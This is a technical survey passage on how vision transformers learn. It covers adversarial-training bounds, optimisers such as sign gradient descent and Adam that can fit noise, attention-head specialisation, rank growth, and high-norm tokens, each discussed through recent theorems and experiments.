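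Jiang and colleagues also added noise to the borders of MNIST digits and trained a network on 3,000 to 8,400 images. The network had two attention layers with four heads each. The test loss fell with more images and with a higher SNR. These results confirm the direction of both effects but don't confirm the formula.

In the theory, harmful overfitting means a high cross-entropy loss, not necessarily a high error rate. A network whose predictions on new images are all close to zero has a loss of about 0.69, even if every prediction has the right sign. Another limitation is the strong noise patch. Jiang and colleagues say that their proof relies heavily on it, because it determines in advance which noise patch would receive the most attention.

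### What adversarial training changes

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. Adversarial training defends against such changes by altering every training image in the most damaging way before each step. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analyse adversarial training for the same network, with noise patches of equal strength. The attacker may move each patch by a distance of up to $\tau$. Clean error is the error rate on unaltered new images, and robust error is the rate after an attacker alters them.

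The outcome depends on the size of $\tau$ relative to the signal. Here $d_h$ is the dimension of queries and keys.

| | Small perturbations | Moderate perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Size of $\tau$ | Up to order $\lVert\mu\rVert/\log d_h$ | Well above that, up to order $\lVert\mu\rVert$ |
| Requirement on $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ | At least order 1 | At least order $1/\epsilon$ |
| Attention | Learns much as in ordinary training | Stays close to uniform |
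| Training steps | Order $1/(\eta\,\epsilon\,\lVert\mu\rVert^2)$ | $P$ times as many |

In both ranges, the robust training loss falls to $\epsilon$, and the errors on new images satisfy

$$\text{clean error} \le e^{-C d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2}, \qquad \text{robust error} \le e^{-C d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\,(1-\tau/\|\mu\|)^2}$$

for some constant $C$. If the clean bound is one in 100 million, an attacker who can move each patch by half the signal's length weakens the guarantee to one in 100. These bounds concern the error rate itself, so they are more informative than a bound on the loss.

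Attention fails before the rest of the network because the softmax turns changes in logits into multiplicative changes in weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that small perturbations change an attention weight by a factor of at most about 1.4. Moderate perturbations cancel the difference between the updates for signal and noise, so attention stays in its starting state and the transformer behaves like a linear classifier. The value matrix can still learn the signal, but it needs more data. With a target loss of 0.01 and 16 patches, moderate perturbations raise the required $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ about 100-fold and the number of steps 16-fold, ignoring constants.

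Zhang and colleagues show that every classifier has a robust error of at least 25% once the perturbation size $\tau$ reaches $\|\mu\|$. The limit is stricter than this, because the two signals are orthogonal and the point halfway between them is only $0.71\,\|\mu\|$ from each. An attacker who can move a patch that far can make both classes look the same, and any classifier then gets at least half of the cases wrong. The favourable bounds can therefore hold only below $0.71\,\|\mu\|$, which the phrase "order $\|\mu\|$" does not make clear.

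In simulations with up to 22 training images, clean and robust accuracy were both high when $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ was above a constant threshold and low when it was below. The theorem proves only that a large enough $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is sufficient, so the low accuracy below the threshold is an experimental finding. The main attack had $\tau = 0.05\,\|\mu\|$. With $d_h = 128$, the limit for small perturbations is about $0.2\,\|\mu\|$ if we ignore constants, so these runs are in the range where attention can still learn. Zhang and colleagues found similar patterns on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, including with a full-size ViT-Base. In those tests they added noise to every pixel, so the images had no separate signal and noise patches.

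They also suggest that noisy copies of training images can help if the gain in $N$ outweighs the loss in SNR. The theorem doesn't directly support this, because $N$ counts independent images. A copy repeats the original's noise along with its signal, so it strengthens both.

### What changes when every weight moves equally

So far the signal has had an advantage because many images add to its gradient. An optimiser that ignores the size of the gradient removes this advantage. Sign gradient descent moves every weight by the same amount $\eta$ and uses only the sign of its gradient:

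$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_w L)$$

Sign gradient descent is a simplified version of Adam, the optimiser that most researchers use to train transformers. Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by the square root of its average recent squared gradient. Without the averaging, this division leaves only the gradient's sign.

In *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) study images with two patches. The signal patch is $y\mu$, where $y$ is the label and $\mu$ has one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The noise patch has $s$ nonzero coordinates in random places. As in the model of Jiang and colleagues, the query, key and value matrices all start at small random values and are trained.

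Their main simulation has 20 images and 2,000 dimensions. Each noise patch has 80 nonzero coordinates and a length of about 2, twice that of the signal. The next table shows how fast the value scores initially change. Each row omits a factor common to its entries, and this factor differs between rows.

| Optimiser | Change along the signal | Change along one image's noise | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
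| Gradient descent | $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 = 1$ | $\lVert\xi\rVert^2/N = 0.2$ | Signal, 5 times |
| Sign gradient descent | $\lVert\mu\rVert_1 = 1$ | $\lVert\xi\rVert_1 \approx 14$ | Noise, 14 times |

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. The factor $1/N$ has disappeared because a weight that only one image affects moves as far as a weight that all 20 affect. (The table assumes that no two images have noise in the same coordinates. Overlaps reduce the 14 to about 12.)

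The comparison also depends on how many coordinates the signal occupies. If we spread the same signal evenly over 80 coordinates, its length is still 1, but the absolute values of its coordinates sum to about 9. The noise then moves only 1.6 times as fast as the signal. Spreading the signal like this amounts to rotating all the patches, which makes no systematic difference to gradient descent but can greatly change what sign gradient descent learns. The theorem covers only signals with a few nonzero coordinates, and the signals in the synthetic experiments always have exactly one.

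### How noise takes over attention

Li and colleagues follow each row of the query and key matrices separately. A logit is a sum over rows, and each row contributes the query patch's component times the key patch's component. If a row's two components have the same sign, it raises the logit. Training goes through four stages, with these step numbers in the main simulation:

| Steps | What changes |
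|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The value scores of the training noise begin to grow steadily. The signal's score stays negligible by comparison. |
| 2 to 10 | In almost every row, the query and key components along an image's noise take the same sign, which raises the noise-noise logit. |
| 10 to 40 | The query component along the signal takes the sign that most of the images' noise components have in that row. The key component takes the opposite sign. |
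| 40 to 2,000 | Attention from noise to signal falls to nearly zero. Noise components with the minority sign then switch to the majority sign. |

The alignment in the second stage is almost complete. With 100 rows and 20 images, there are 2,000 pairs of components. About 52% had matching signs at the start, as expected by chance, and 98% did after ten steps.

In the third stage, a noise query and the signal key tend to have opposite signs, which lowers the noise-signal logit and turns attention away from the signal. By about step 150, the noise patches hardly attend to the signal, while the signal patch still divides its attention evenly. Later, the signal patch also shifts its attention to the noise. According to the theorem, the loss is still high at the end of the fourth stage, so attention has already shifted to the noise before the network fits the training data.

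From then on the loss falls exponentially. Each step raises the value scores of the training noise by about the same amount, so the margin by which the network fits each image grows linearly with the number of steps. Reaching a training loss of 0.0001 therefore takes about twice as many steps as reaching 0.01. For gradient descent, the theorem of Jiang and colleagues implies about 100 times as many, because the gradients shrink as the loss does.

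The test loss, however, stays above a constant. A new image contains new noise, which the network hasn't memorised, and the signal's value score is too small to give a confident prediction. The starting weights determine whether the prediction is also wrong. Li and colleagues show that if these weights are small enough, the weak signal outweighs the random scores of new noise, and almost all predictions have the right sign. With larger starting weights, the error rate is close to 50%. "Poor generalisation" in their theorem therefore means low confidence, sometimes with low accuracy as well.

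### Is the optimiser to blame, or the noise?

The theorem doesn't settle whether the optimiser itself matters, because it assumes very strong noise. With $N$ images, a noise patch must be at least $N^2$ times as long as the signal, ignoring constants, which is 400 times for 20 images. With noise that strong, gradient descent would also strengthen the noise about $N^3$ times faster than the signal. The evidence that the optimiser matters comes from experiments with weaker noise.

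In the simulations, where the noise is only twice as long as the signal, gradient descent avoided memorising noise and left little difference between training and test loss. But it barely trained attention and did not learn to find the signal. After 600 steps, its attention weights had only begun to move from their starting value of 1/2, while those of sign gradient descent and Adam had almost converged. With ten patches, the queries and keys hardly changed under gradient descent even at a learning rate of 1, whereas sign gradient descent concentrated attention on a single noise patch in every image.

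Training with Adam went through the same stages as with sign gradient descent, except that the queries' noise components didn't switch sign in the last stage. Li and colleagues attribute this to Adam's momentum, a running average of past gradients, which can outweigh the very small gradients at that point.

In a test on images, a small transformer learned to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST. The images had dimmed digits and noise added to a border seven pixels wide, so with 7 × 7 patches, 12 of the 16 patches contained noise. Gradient descent, sign gradient descent and Adam all used the full set of 2,000 training images at every step and reached a training loss below 0.05. Gradient descent had the lowest test loss at every noise level. However, it trained for 500 passes with a learning rate chosen separately for different noise levels, while the other two trained for 200 passes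 at one fixed rate. Some of the difference in test loss may come from this tuning.

Zou, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization*, do prove a difference between the optimisers, but for convolutional networks. They trained a two-layer network from the same random start with gradient descent and with full-batch Adam. Their data also have one feature patch and one noise patch, but the noise vector is shorter than the feature vector and contains a weak copy of the other class's feature. Both optimisers classify every training image correctly, but gradient descent has almost no test error, while Adam does no better than guessing. Adam fits the noise patches, including the weak copy of the other class's feature, and only that copy carries over to new images.

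Penalising large weights doesn't help, because Adam has already fitted the noise by the time the penalty matters. Zou and colleagues also prove that when the loss is convex, any such penalty leads Adam and gradient descent to the same solution. The difference between them therefore depends on a non-convex loss, where what is fitted early can persist. Training an attention layer is also non-convex, but nobody has proved the corresponding result for one. Adam's wrong predictions also depend on the weak copy of the wrong feature in the data, since memorising noise alone doesn't have to cause them.

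### Why Adam still works on transformers

Adam trains transformers far better than gradient descent does. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, tested whether this is because Adam copes better with the randomness of small batches. They increased the batch size up to the whole dataset, which removes that randomness. On language transformers, the gap in training loss between Adam and gradient descent didn't shrink, and on some tasks it grew. With full batches, sign gradient descent with momentum closed most of the gap. With small batches, the sign method did poorly, sometimes worse than plain stochastic gradient descent.

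This result is compatible with the theory of Li and colleagues. Kunstner and colleagues compared training losses, and sign gradient descent also fits the training data faster in the patch model. In the theory, however, the resulting network may have fitted noise instead of signal. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult to check on many real tasks, because gradient descent doesn't reach a low training loss and so provides no well-fitted network to compare with Adam's. The comparison is also incomplete for vision transformers, because the image experiments of Kunstner and colleagues used convolutional networks, for which Adam's advantage was smaller and less consistent.

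Batch size may explain part of the remaining disagreement, since both theories of noise fitting assume full batches. Suppose sign gradient descent uses one image per step in the simulation with 20 images. In each pass through the data, the signal's weights move at all 20 steps, but the weights for one image's noise move only when that image comes up, because their gradient is zero otherwise. Each pass changes the signal's value score by $20\eta$ and the noise patch's by $14\eta$, so the signal now leads. Adam takes larger steps on weights that rarely get a gradient, because its average of squared gradients is small for them. With Adam, the same calculation gives noise a lead of about 3 to 1, compared with 14 to 1 for full batches. These figures apply only to the first steps of an idealised model, but they suggest that full-batch experiments overstate the problem.

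### Rescaling by the covariance

Training can be fast without worsening the test loss. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, first released in March 2026, analyses optimisers that rescale whole directions instead of single weights. They do this by preconditioning, which means multiplying the gradient by a matrix before each step. The method in this paper, Hera, builds the matrix from the covariance of the tokens that enter each layer.

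In this linear regression task, a network of softmax attention layers has to predict a target, $\Phi x$ plus noise, for each of $n$ Gaussian tokens $x$. With one layer and infinitely many tokens, attention adds a linear correction $U\Sigma Q^\top x$ to each token, where $U$ is the value matrix, $Q$ the attention matrix and $\Sigma$ the token covariance. Ordinary gradient steps depend on $\Sigma$, so the network tends to learn high-variance directions faster, as in Maulen-Soto and Boyer's result on principal components. Hera changes coordinates so that the correction becomes a product of two trainable matrices with no $\Sigma$ between them.

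The convergence theorem is for a restricted variant called Hera-PSD. Its excess test loss, beyond the unavoidable noise, after $t$ steps is at most

$$A\,e^{-ct} + \frac{B}{n}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The bound doesn't get worse with more layers, even though all of them train at once. $B$ grows roughly as $d^4$, so doubling the token dimension calls for about 16 times as many tokens. The theorem also needs a suitable starting point, an added penalty, and a target correction that is symmetric and positive definite.

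In a small experiment, three-layer networks predicted the next state of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion, after training on 500 examples. Hera had the lowest mean squared test error at 0.041, followed by Hera-PSD at 0.273, Muon (a recent optimiser for weight matrices) at 1.83 and AdamW (a common version of Adam) at 2.22. However, Hera has no convergence theorem, and Hera-PSD ran without the penalty that its theorem requires.

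The result doesn't contradict the harmful overfitting of sign gradient descent, because the two settings differ in how much the network can memorise. Hera-PSD's guarantee assumes a fixed dimension and many tokens, so there are too few trainable parameters to fit the noise in every target. The simulation of Li and colleagues uses 40 patches in 2,000 dimensions, so each image has its own noise directions. Hera also has to invert the token covariance, which is impossible with fewer tokens than dimensions. A version adapted to that case might strengthen rare noise directions as sign gradient descent does, since it would also treat strong and weak directions equally.

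The findings are consistent if equalising steps generally speeds up training but harms predictions when three conditions hold: the network can memorise each image's noise, it sees the same noise many times, and the signal occupies few coordinates. Large image datasets and random crops make the first two less likely. To test this explanation, researchers could train the same vision transformer with each optimiser to the same training loss, while varying the batch size and rotating the patch coordinates to spread out the signal. If the explanation is right, Adam's disadvantage should shrink with smaller batches and more spread-out signals, while gradient descent's results should hardly change. Researchers should report error rates as well as losses because, under the theory of sign gradient descent, a network with a high test loss can still classify almost every image correctly.

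## Do vision transformers with many heads and layers learn in the predicted order?

Full vision transformers tend to learn simple, consistent features first, as the one-layer theories predict, but most of the evidence is indirect. A direct test would record how strongly a position favours a given feature at each training step, in a network that meets the theory's assumptions. Experiments on full networks usually measure coarser quantities, such as accuracy, the rank of a weight matrix or the layer where a feature appears. Most of the theories also cover only a single head.

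### How heads come to differ

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, study a single attention layer with several heads that must pick out the one relevant token in a sequence. Every token contains random noise, and the relevant one also contains a signal $\sum_f \theta_f v_f$, where the directions $v_f$ are the same in every sequence and the strengths $\theta_f$ vary. Head $h$ has one trainable vector $k_h$ and gives each token $X_q$ the logit $\langle k_h, X_q\rangle$. Each head outputs its attention-weighted average of the tokens, and the prediction is the unweighted average of the heads' outputs.

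Suppose the signal has two directions, one with constant strength and another, $v_2$, whose sign is random. Attending to the constant direction helps in every sequence, so all heads align with it first. A head aligned with $+v_2$ attends more to the relevant token when the sign is positive and less when it is negative, and at zero alignment these effects cancel in the average gradient. But random starting weights give each head a slight alignment with either $+v_2$ or $-v_2$. This alignment grows exponentially until some heads cover the positive sign and others the negative one, which a single attention vector can't do.

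The split takes longer in higher dimensions. A random vector in 10,000 dimensions has an initial alignment of about 0.01 with any fixed direction, so the alignment has to grow about 100-fold. In a million dimensions it has to grow about 1,000-fold, which takes 1.5 times as long. In a simulation with 10,000 dimensions and two heads, both heads turned towards the constant direction at about time 1 and split at about time 10. Sagitova and colleagues prove that the time to learn the constant direction doesn't depend on the dimension $d$, while the time until the split grows as $\log d$. The second result assumes a small average signal and small starting weights.

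The heads then learn the varying directions in order of the variance of $\theta_f$ along them, largest first. While the alignments are small, each grows at a rate proportional to that variance. If one direction has four times the variance of another, its alignment grows 100-fold while the other's triples. Maulen-Soto and Boyer's attention layer also learns high-variance directions faster, but its rate depends on the square of the variance. The proof covers only the start of the split. For the later directions, the evidence is a heuristic argument and numerical solutions of the training equations.

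Ordinary softmax heads learn combinations of directions, such as $v_1+v_2$ and $v_1-v_2$, rather than one direction each. When the researchers trained ten heads to detect tokens containing MNIST digits, each head's vector mixed several digits.

Heads that don't match the current sequence also add noise, because their attention weights still have to sum to 1. Suppose the signal has a single direction with a random sign, and each of two heads handles one sign. When the signal is strong, one head attends to the relevant token and the other to the remaining tokens, so half of the output comes from the wrong tokens. Sagitova and colleagues prove that ordinary softmax attention can't remove this error if a signal and its opposite both occur with substantial probability. Giving each head a trainable weight that is the same for every sequence doesn't solve the problem, because the head that should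 be ignored changes between sequences. Adding a constant to the softmax denominator helps, because a head's attention weights can then sum to less than 1.

Staged learning seems to occur in more settings than this harm from unneeded heads. Sagitova and colleagues point to theories of in-context learning, in which a network infers a regression task from examples in its input. In these theories, heads also emerge in stages, but redundant heads become harmless. Earlier studies of trained language models found that heads emerge in stages and that researchers can remove many of them with little loss.

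The simulations test the theorem directly, but in the same simplified model that the theorem assumes. This model has only one layer, no position vectors and no trainable value matrices, so it is still unclear how far the theorem applies to a vision transformer.

### A few directions at a time

Another prediction concerns the rank of a head's query-key product. Each independent pairing of a query direction with a key direction adds one to this rank, so the rank is a rough count of the separate correlations in the product.

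Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, prove that this count rises by at most one at a time in a transformer whose attention matrices are all diagonal. Each diagonal entry of the query-key product is then a product of two trainable numbers, $u_i v_i$. Gradient flow changes them by

$$\dot u_i = v_i\, g_i, \qquad \dot v_i = u_i\, g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss would fall if the product rose. While the weights are small, $g_i$ is nearly constant, and both numbers grow exponentially at the rate $|g_i|$. If they start at a size of about $\alpha$, they reach a size of order one after a time of about $\log(1/\alpha)/|g_i|$.

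With $\alpha = 0.0001$ and rates of 1 and 0.5, the factors of the faster entry reach size 1 at time 9.2, when those of the slower entry have reached only 0.01. The loss hardly changes for most of this time and then falls quickly. The values of $g_i$ change once the first entry has settled, and the remaining entries continue to grow from their current sizes. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateaus but not the drops, so the stages become more distinct.

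The theorem assumes that no two entries become large at once. This assumption fails for the data of Jelassi and colleagues, because the groups of positions are interchangeable and all emerge together. Sagitova and colleagues likewise find that directions of equal strength emerge together. Features must therefore differ in strength or usefulness to be learned one by one, which is plausible for photographs but not for the symmetric images in many of the proofs.

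Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained ordinary vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using Adam and training all layers. For each query-key product, they computed the stable rank of its change since the start of training. Stable rank is a smoothed version of rank, equal to the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For example, singular values of 2, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.5. The stable rank of the change rose gradually and stayed low compared with that of the initial matrix. It rose more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

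These experiments agree with the theorem only loosely. The theorem doesn't cover Adam, non-diagonal matrices or the cross-entropy loss, under which weights may never settle at finite values. It also predicts a sequence of plateaus and jumps, while a gradual rise in rank could come from many directions growing at once at different speeds. The best support for the mechanism comes from a further experiment on CIFAR-10 with a six-layer network, in which smaller starting weights led to lower ranks and clearer stages, as the theorem predicts. None of these measurements show which visual features the new directions represent.

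### Averages before shapes

Accuracy during training gives some information about which features a transformer learns first. The simplest statistics of a class of images are its mean (the average image) and its covariance (how pairs of pixels vary together). Edges and shapes depend largely on higher-order statistics, which involve three or more pixels.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, tested when networks start using each kind of statistic. They built synthetic copies of the CIFAR-10 training set that preserve some of its statistics but not others. They trained the same network, from the same starting weights, on the real images and on each copy, and tested every version on real images. If a network trained on a copy is as accurate at some point in training as the one trained on real images, the statistics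 missing from the copy have not yet helped the network trained on real images.

The table shows how long the accuracies matched for ResNet18, a convolutional network.

| Synthetic training set | What it preserves | Steps with matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from one Gaussian distribution per class | Mean and covariance | About 50 |
| Images from one generative network per class | Mean, covariance and some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 |
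| Images from a diffusion model | A closer match to the higher-order statistics | About 2,000 |

A vision transformer went through the same sequence, although these step counts don't apply to it. Refinetti and colleagues call this pattern a distributional simplicity bias and derive it mathematically for a single artificial neuron. The neuron's weights first align with the difference between the two class means, then with a direction that also accounts for the covariances, and finally shift to use fourth-order statistics.

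This order fits the theories in which output weights learn before attention. Under uniform attention, a value vector that starts at zero first moves along the difference between the class means. Content-content attention depends on more than the class means, because its logits multiply the content of two patches and the prediction multiplies the result by the content of the attended patch. Its first effect on the prediction therefore depends on products of three pixel values.

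The experiment supports the general idea that gradient descent uses simple statistics first, but it doesn't show that attention learns in the way the theorems describe. It measures accuracy, not attention weights, and networks without attention show the same bias.

A follow-up, *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024), reversed the design by training networks only on real images and testing them on synthetic ones throughout training. It used ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network, and Swin Transformer V2, which computes attention within local windows. One test altered the images of one class as little as possible while giving them the mean, or the mean and covariance, of another class. A network that relies on those statistics should assign the altered images to the second class, even though a person would still see the first.

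On CIFAR-10, this happened early in training. Between about 16 and 4,096 steps, all the networks tended to assign images with altered pixel statistics to the second class, and the effect peaked at about 512 steps. When the researchers altered the covariances as well, ConvNeXt assigned over 40% of the images to the second class at about 1,024 steps, compared with 10% for random guessing. (The learning rate was still rising during the first 2,000 steps, so these numbers aren't comparable with those for ResNet18.)

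By the end of training, the networks relied much less on these statistics, and accuracy on the synthetic images often fell below chance. The decline was small on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where means and covariances are enough to produce fairly realistic images. Network size made little difference.

The decline shows, as the first study could not, that networks can stop relying on what they learned first instead of only adding finer features to it. In most of the one-layer theorems, a feature that gains weight early keeps it. The experiment is closer to the focus and dilution that Chen and colleagues describe, where attention to the most common symbol rises and then weakens. But it doesn't test their theorem, because it measures the network's answers rather than its attention.

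### Which layers settle first?

A network's predictions don't show where in the network a feature develops. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed features across layers and training time. They trained a small 12-layer vision transformer for 300 passes over ImageNet and examined its class token.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder at each layer and checkpoint they studied. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a larger set, and these used about 32 of 960 features for each class token. To look for a feature at another layer or checkpoint, the researchers ranked the test images by how strongly the feature responded to them in each place. If the two rankings were similar, they counted the feature as present in both. They then calculated the average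 layer in which each feature was detectable at each checkpoint.

Features moved between layers mainly early in training, and mostly towards earlier layers, so a feature that was at first detectable only deep in the network often became detectable at an earlier layer. Where this movement was strongest, it averaged about 2.5 layers. At most about 4% of the features in any set the researchers selected, regardless of the layer or point in training, moved more than one layer deeper.

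Deeper layers settled earlier and more completely than shallow ones. Early-layer features often lasted a long time but were less tied to one layer. Features specific to a single class became more common, rising from about 8% of the analysed active features in the first epoch to 33% in the last. A feature's type had no clear relation to its movement. A second network, trained on a dataset with ten broad classes, had a similar overall pattern of movement.

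The one-layer theorems don't cover these findings, because a one-layer model has no second layer for a feature to move to. The early settling of deep layers is only analogous to output weights learning before attention, since all 12 layers contain attention.

The training recipe may also explain part of the result. Järve and colleagues scaled the learning rate by a factor of 0.75 per layer. This method usually gives earlier layers smaller rates, so the first layer's rate would be about 4% of the last layer's. Deep layers might then settle first because they take larger steps. Training the same network with equal rates would separate the two explanations. The study also covers only supervised training and the class token, whereas the theories of masked reconstruction and position groups concern the patches.

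### An easy digit beside a harder object

When two features predict the label equally well, gradient descent may learn only the easier one. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, tested this with images that join an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. For instance, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half determines the label. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained networks on these pairs for three epochs, then replaced one half of each test image at random.

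| Network | Both halves intact | Digit randomised | Object randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 100% | 48.6% | 99.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | 100% | 52.8% | 95.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 100% | 48.3% | 99.9% |

Guessing would give 50%. The smaller vision transformer, ViT-B/16, therefore relied almost entirely on the digit, although its attention could reach every part of the image. The larger one used the object slightly more. Attention in ViT-B/16 concentrated around the digit in later layers but not in the first.

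The one-layer theories suggest why this might happen. Images of the same digit share strokes in similar places, so their updates add up in a consistent direction. Cars differ in colour, angle and position, so their updates cancel more. Once the digit is enough to classify the training images, little error remains to drive further learning. With cross-entropy loss and two classes, each image's update is scaled by one minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. This factor falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.01 once the network is 99% confident, so updates to the object's features would then be about fifty times smaller.

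The experiment's results are consistent with this account but don't test it. Pinto and colleagues measured the networks after fine-tuning and didn't track the order in which the networks learned features. The networks had also been pretrained on millions of photographs, which may have made some features easier to use than others. ConvNeXt-B, which has no attention, behaved like ViT-B/16, so any explanation must also apply to networks without attention.

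The digit's perfect reliability is probably another reason the model almost entirely ignores the object. Pinto and colleagues replaced the backgrounds behind objects in ImageNet photographs. ViT-B/16 was right 92.4% of the time when the new background came from an image of the same class and 88.0% when it came from a random other class, so a misleading background lowered its accuracy by only about four percentage points.

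### Content and position in trained attention

The theories also make different predictions about which kind of correlation attention uses. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) measures this in two trained 12-layer networks, a supervised ViT-B/16 and the self-supervised DINOv2-B/14.

The four-block expansion of a logit works only in the first layer. To apply a similar split in later layers, the researchers ran 5,000 ImageNet images through each network and divided each patch's vector into three parts:

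$$h_p(x) = \mu + \pi_p + c_p(x)$$

$\mu$ is the average over all images and positions, and $\pi_p$ is how much the average at position $p$ differs from $\mu$. The remainder $c_p(x)$, which changes from image to image, is treated as content. A linear classifier could not recover a patch's position from this remainder, so the separation worked as intended.

The researchers then calculated how much each combination of parts contributes to the squared size of the logits. Content-content interactions contribute most, followed by content-position interactions, and together these two dominate, especially in deeper layers. In every layer, content-position interactions make up a larger share in DINOv2 than in the supervised network.

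This ranking favours the theories of Li and colleagues and of Jiang, Huang and colleagues, in which feature-feature correlations lead attention to the signal. The feature-position correlations of Huang, Wen and colleagues belong to the second-largest category. But the measurement combines position-content and content-position correlations, so it doesn't show how often attention goes from a position to content, as their theory requires. Position-position correlations, which the theory of Jelassi and colleagues relies on, have a smaller share. In the supervised network, the position parts $\pi_p$ also collapse from a two-dimensional grid to nearly a line by the fifth layer, which leaves less information for grouping positions in later layers.

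However, a large share of the logits doesn't mean the network needs that block. Jelassi and colleagues' position-only network, for example, lost little accuracy on ImageNet. The split also assigns any regularity shared by all images to position. If most photographs show sky at the top, the average effect of that sky goes into $\pi_p$, although it comes from visual content.

Besides their use of labels, the two networks differ in other ways, including patch size and DINOv2's extra tokens. The larger content-position share in DINOv2 is therefore only loosely consistent with a theory of self-supervised learning. Neither theorem of Huang, Wen and colleagues covers DINOv2's combination of losses.

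The strongest support for the one-layer approach is that different heads specialise in different kinds of interaction. Singular value decomposition splits a head's query-key product into independent pairs of directions. In both networks, most of these pairs, and most whole heads, specialised mainly in content, position or a particular mixture of the two. Theories that study one block at a time may therefore each describe some of the heads in a real network. The researchers scaled each kind of interaction separately before comparing pairs, so this result shows where each kind is concentrated, not how large it is.

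DINOv2's query-key products had a higher stable rank than the supervised network's in every layer, so its attention used more pairs of directions. Like the work on attention diversity, the study measured only fully trained networks, so it can show which correlations a network ends up with but not which ones it learned first.

### Uninformative patches that attract attention

In the one-layer theories, attention moves towards patches whose content reduces the loss, so a patch of plain background should lose attention unless it helps with the task. But in large vision transformers, some patches in uniform areas often develop very long vectors in the middle of the network, and later layers attend heavily to them. Researchers call these patches high-norm tokens.

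Such a high-norm patch no longer represents its own part of the image well, but it holds a summary of the whole image. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, trained linear classifiers on single tokens from a large DINOv2 network. ImageNet accuracy was 84.5% with a high-norm token, 73.3% with an ordinary patch from the centre of the image, and 85.6% with the class token.

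In a version of OpenCLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the long vectors appear after the feedforward block of layer 6, so they don't come directly from attention. The block is a small network that processes each patch separately after the attention step. Fewer than ten of its neurons are consistently very active at the patches with long vectors, and these patches then receive high attention. When Jiang, Dravid and colleagues moved the activity of such neurons to other patches, the long vectors and the attention moved with it.

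The network needs this activity, but it can occur outside the image tokens. Setting it to zero reduced OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. Moving it to an extra token outside the image preserved DINOv2's accuracy and gave cleaner attention maps.

The one-layer theories can't produce this behaviour because it takes at least two stages, in which an earlier layer writes information into a patch and later attention reads it. Also, if a theory fixes each patch's value to its original content, a blank patch has nothing to contribute. In the model of Sagitova and colleagues, unmatched heads add noise, so one benefit of a high-norm token may be that it provides a fixed target for unneeded attention, which would keep a head from adding varying noise. But a high-norm token also stores information about the image, so providing that target can't be its only function.

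Starting weights affect how strongly the behaviour develops. Shinnick, Internò and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Core*, trained a small network to complete sequences of nested brackets, which contain no visual information. They then copied its weights, repeated to fill the larger matrices, into a ViT-Base, which they trained on ImageNet. The table compares this network with one trained from ordinary random weights. The last two rows come from 200 ImageNet images.

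| | Random start | Start from bracket training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| High-norm tokens, share of all tokens | 2.20% | 1.39% |
| Peak share of attention that they receive | 50.4% | 17.7% |

With a random start, about four of the 196 patches in an image (2.2%) could attract half of the attention at the layer where the effect was strongest.

To find the cause, Shinnick and colleagues shuffled some of the copied weights before training on images. Shuffling the query and key weights left the effect in place, but shuffling the attention layers' value and output weights returned attention to high-norm tokens to nearly its level with a random start. The improvement therefore comes mostly from the weights that determine what information attention passes on, even though the query and key weights compute the attention. With a more heavily tuned training recipe, the gain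 in classification accuracy disappeared, but some gains in locating and outlining objects remained.

The formula for a single logit allows this influence, because a patch's usefulness depends on its value and on what later layers do with it. But the formula alone doesn't predict that a few background patches will become useful. A theory of high-norm tokens would need at least a trainable feedforward block followed by a second attention layer, with starting weights that can be nonzero.
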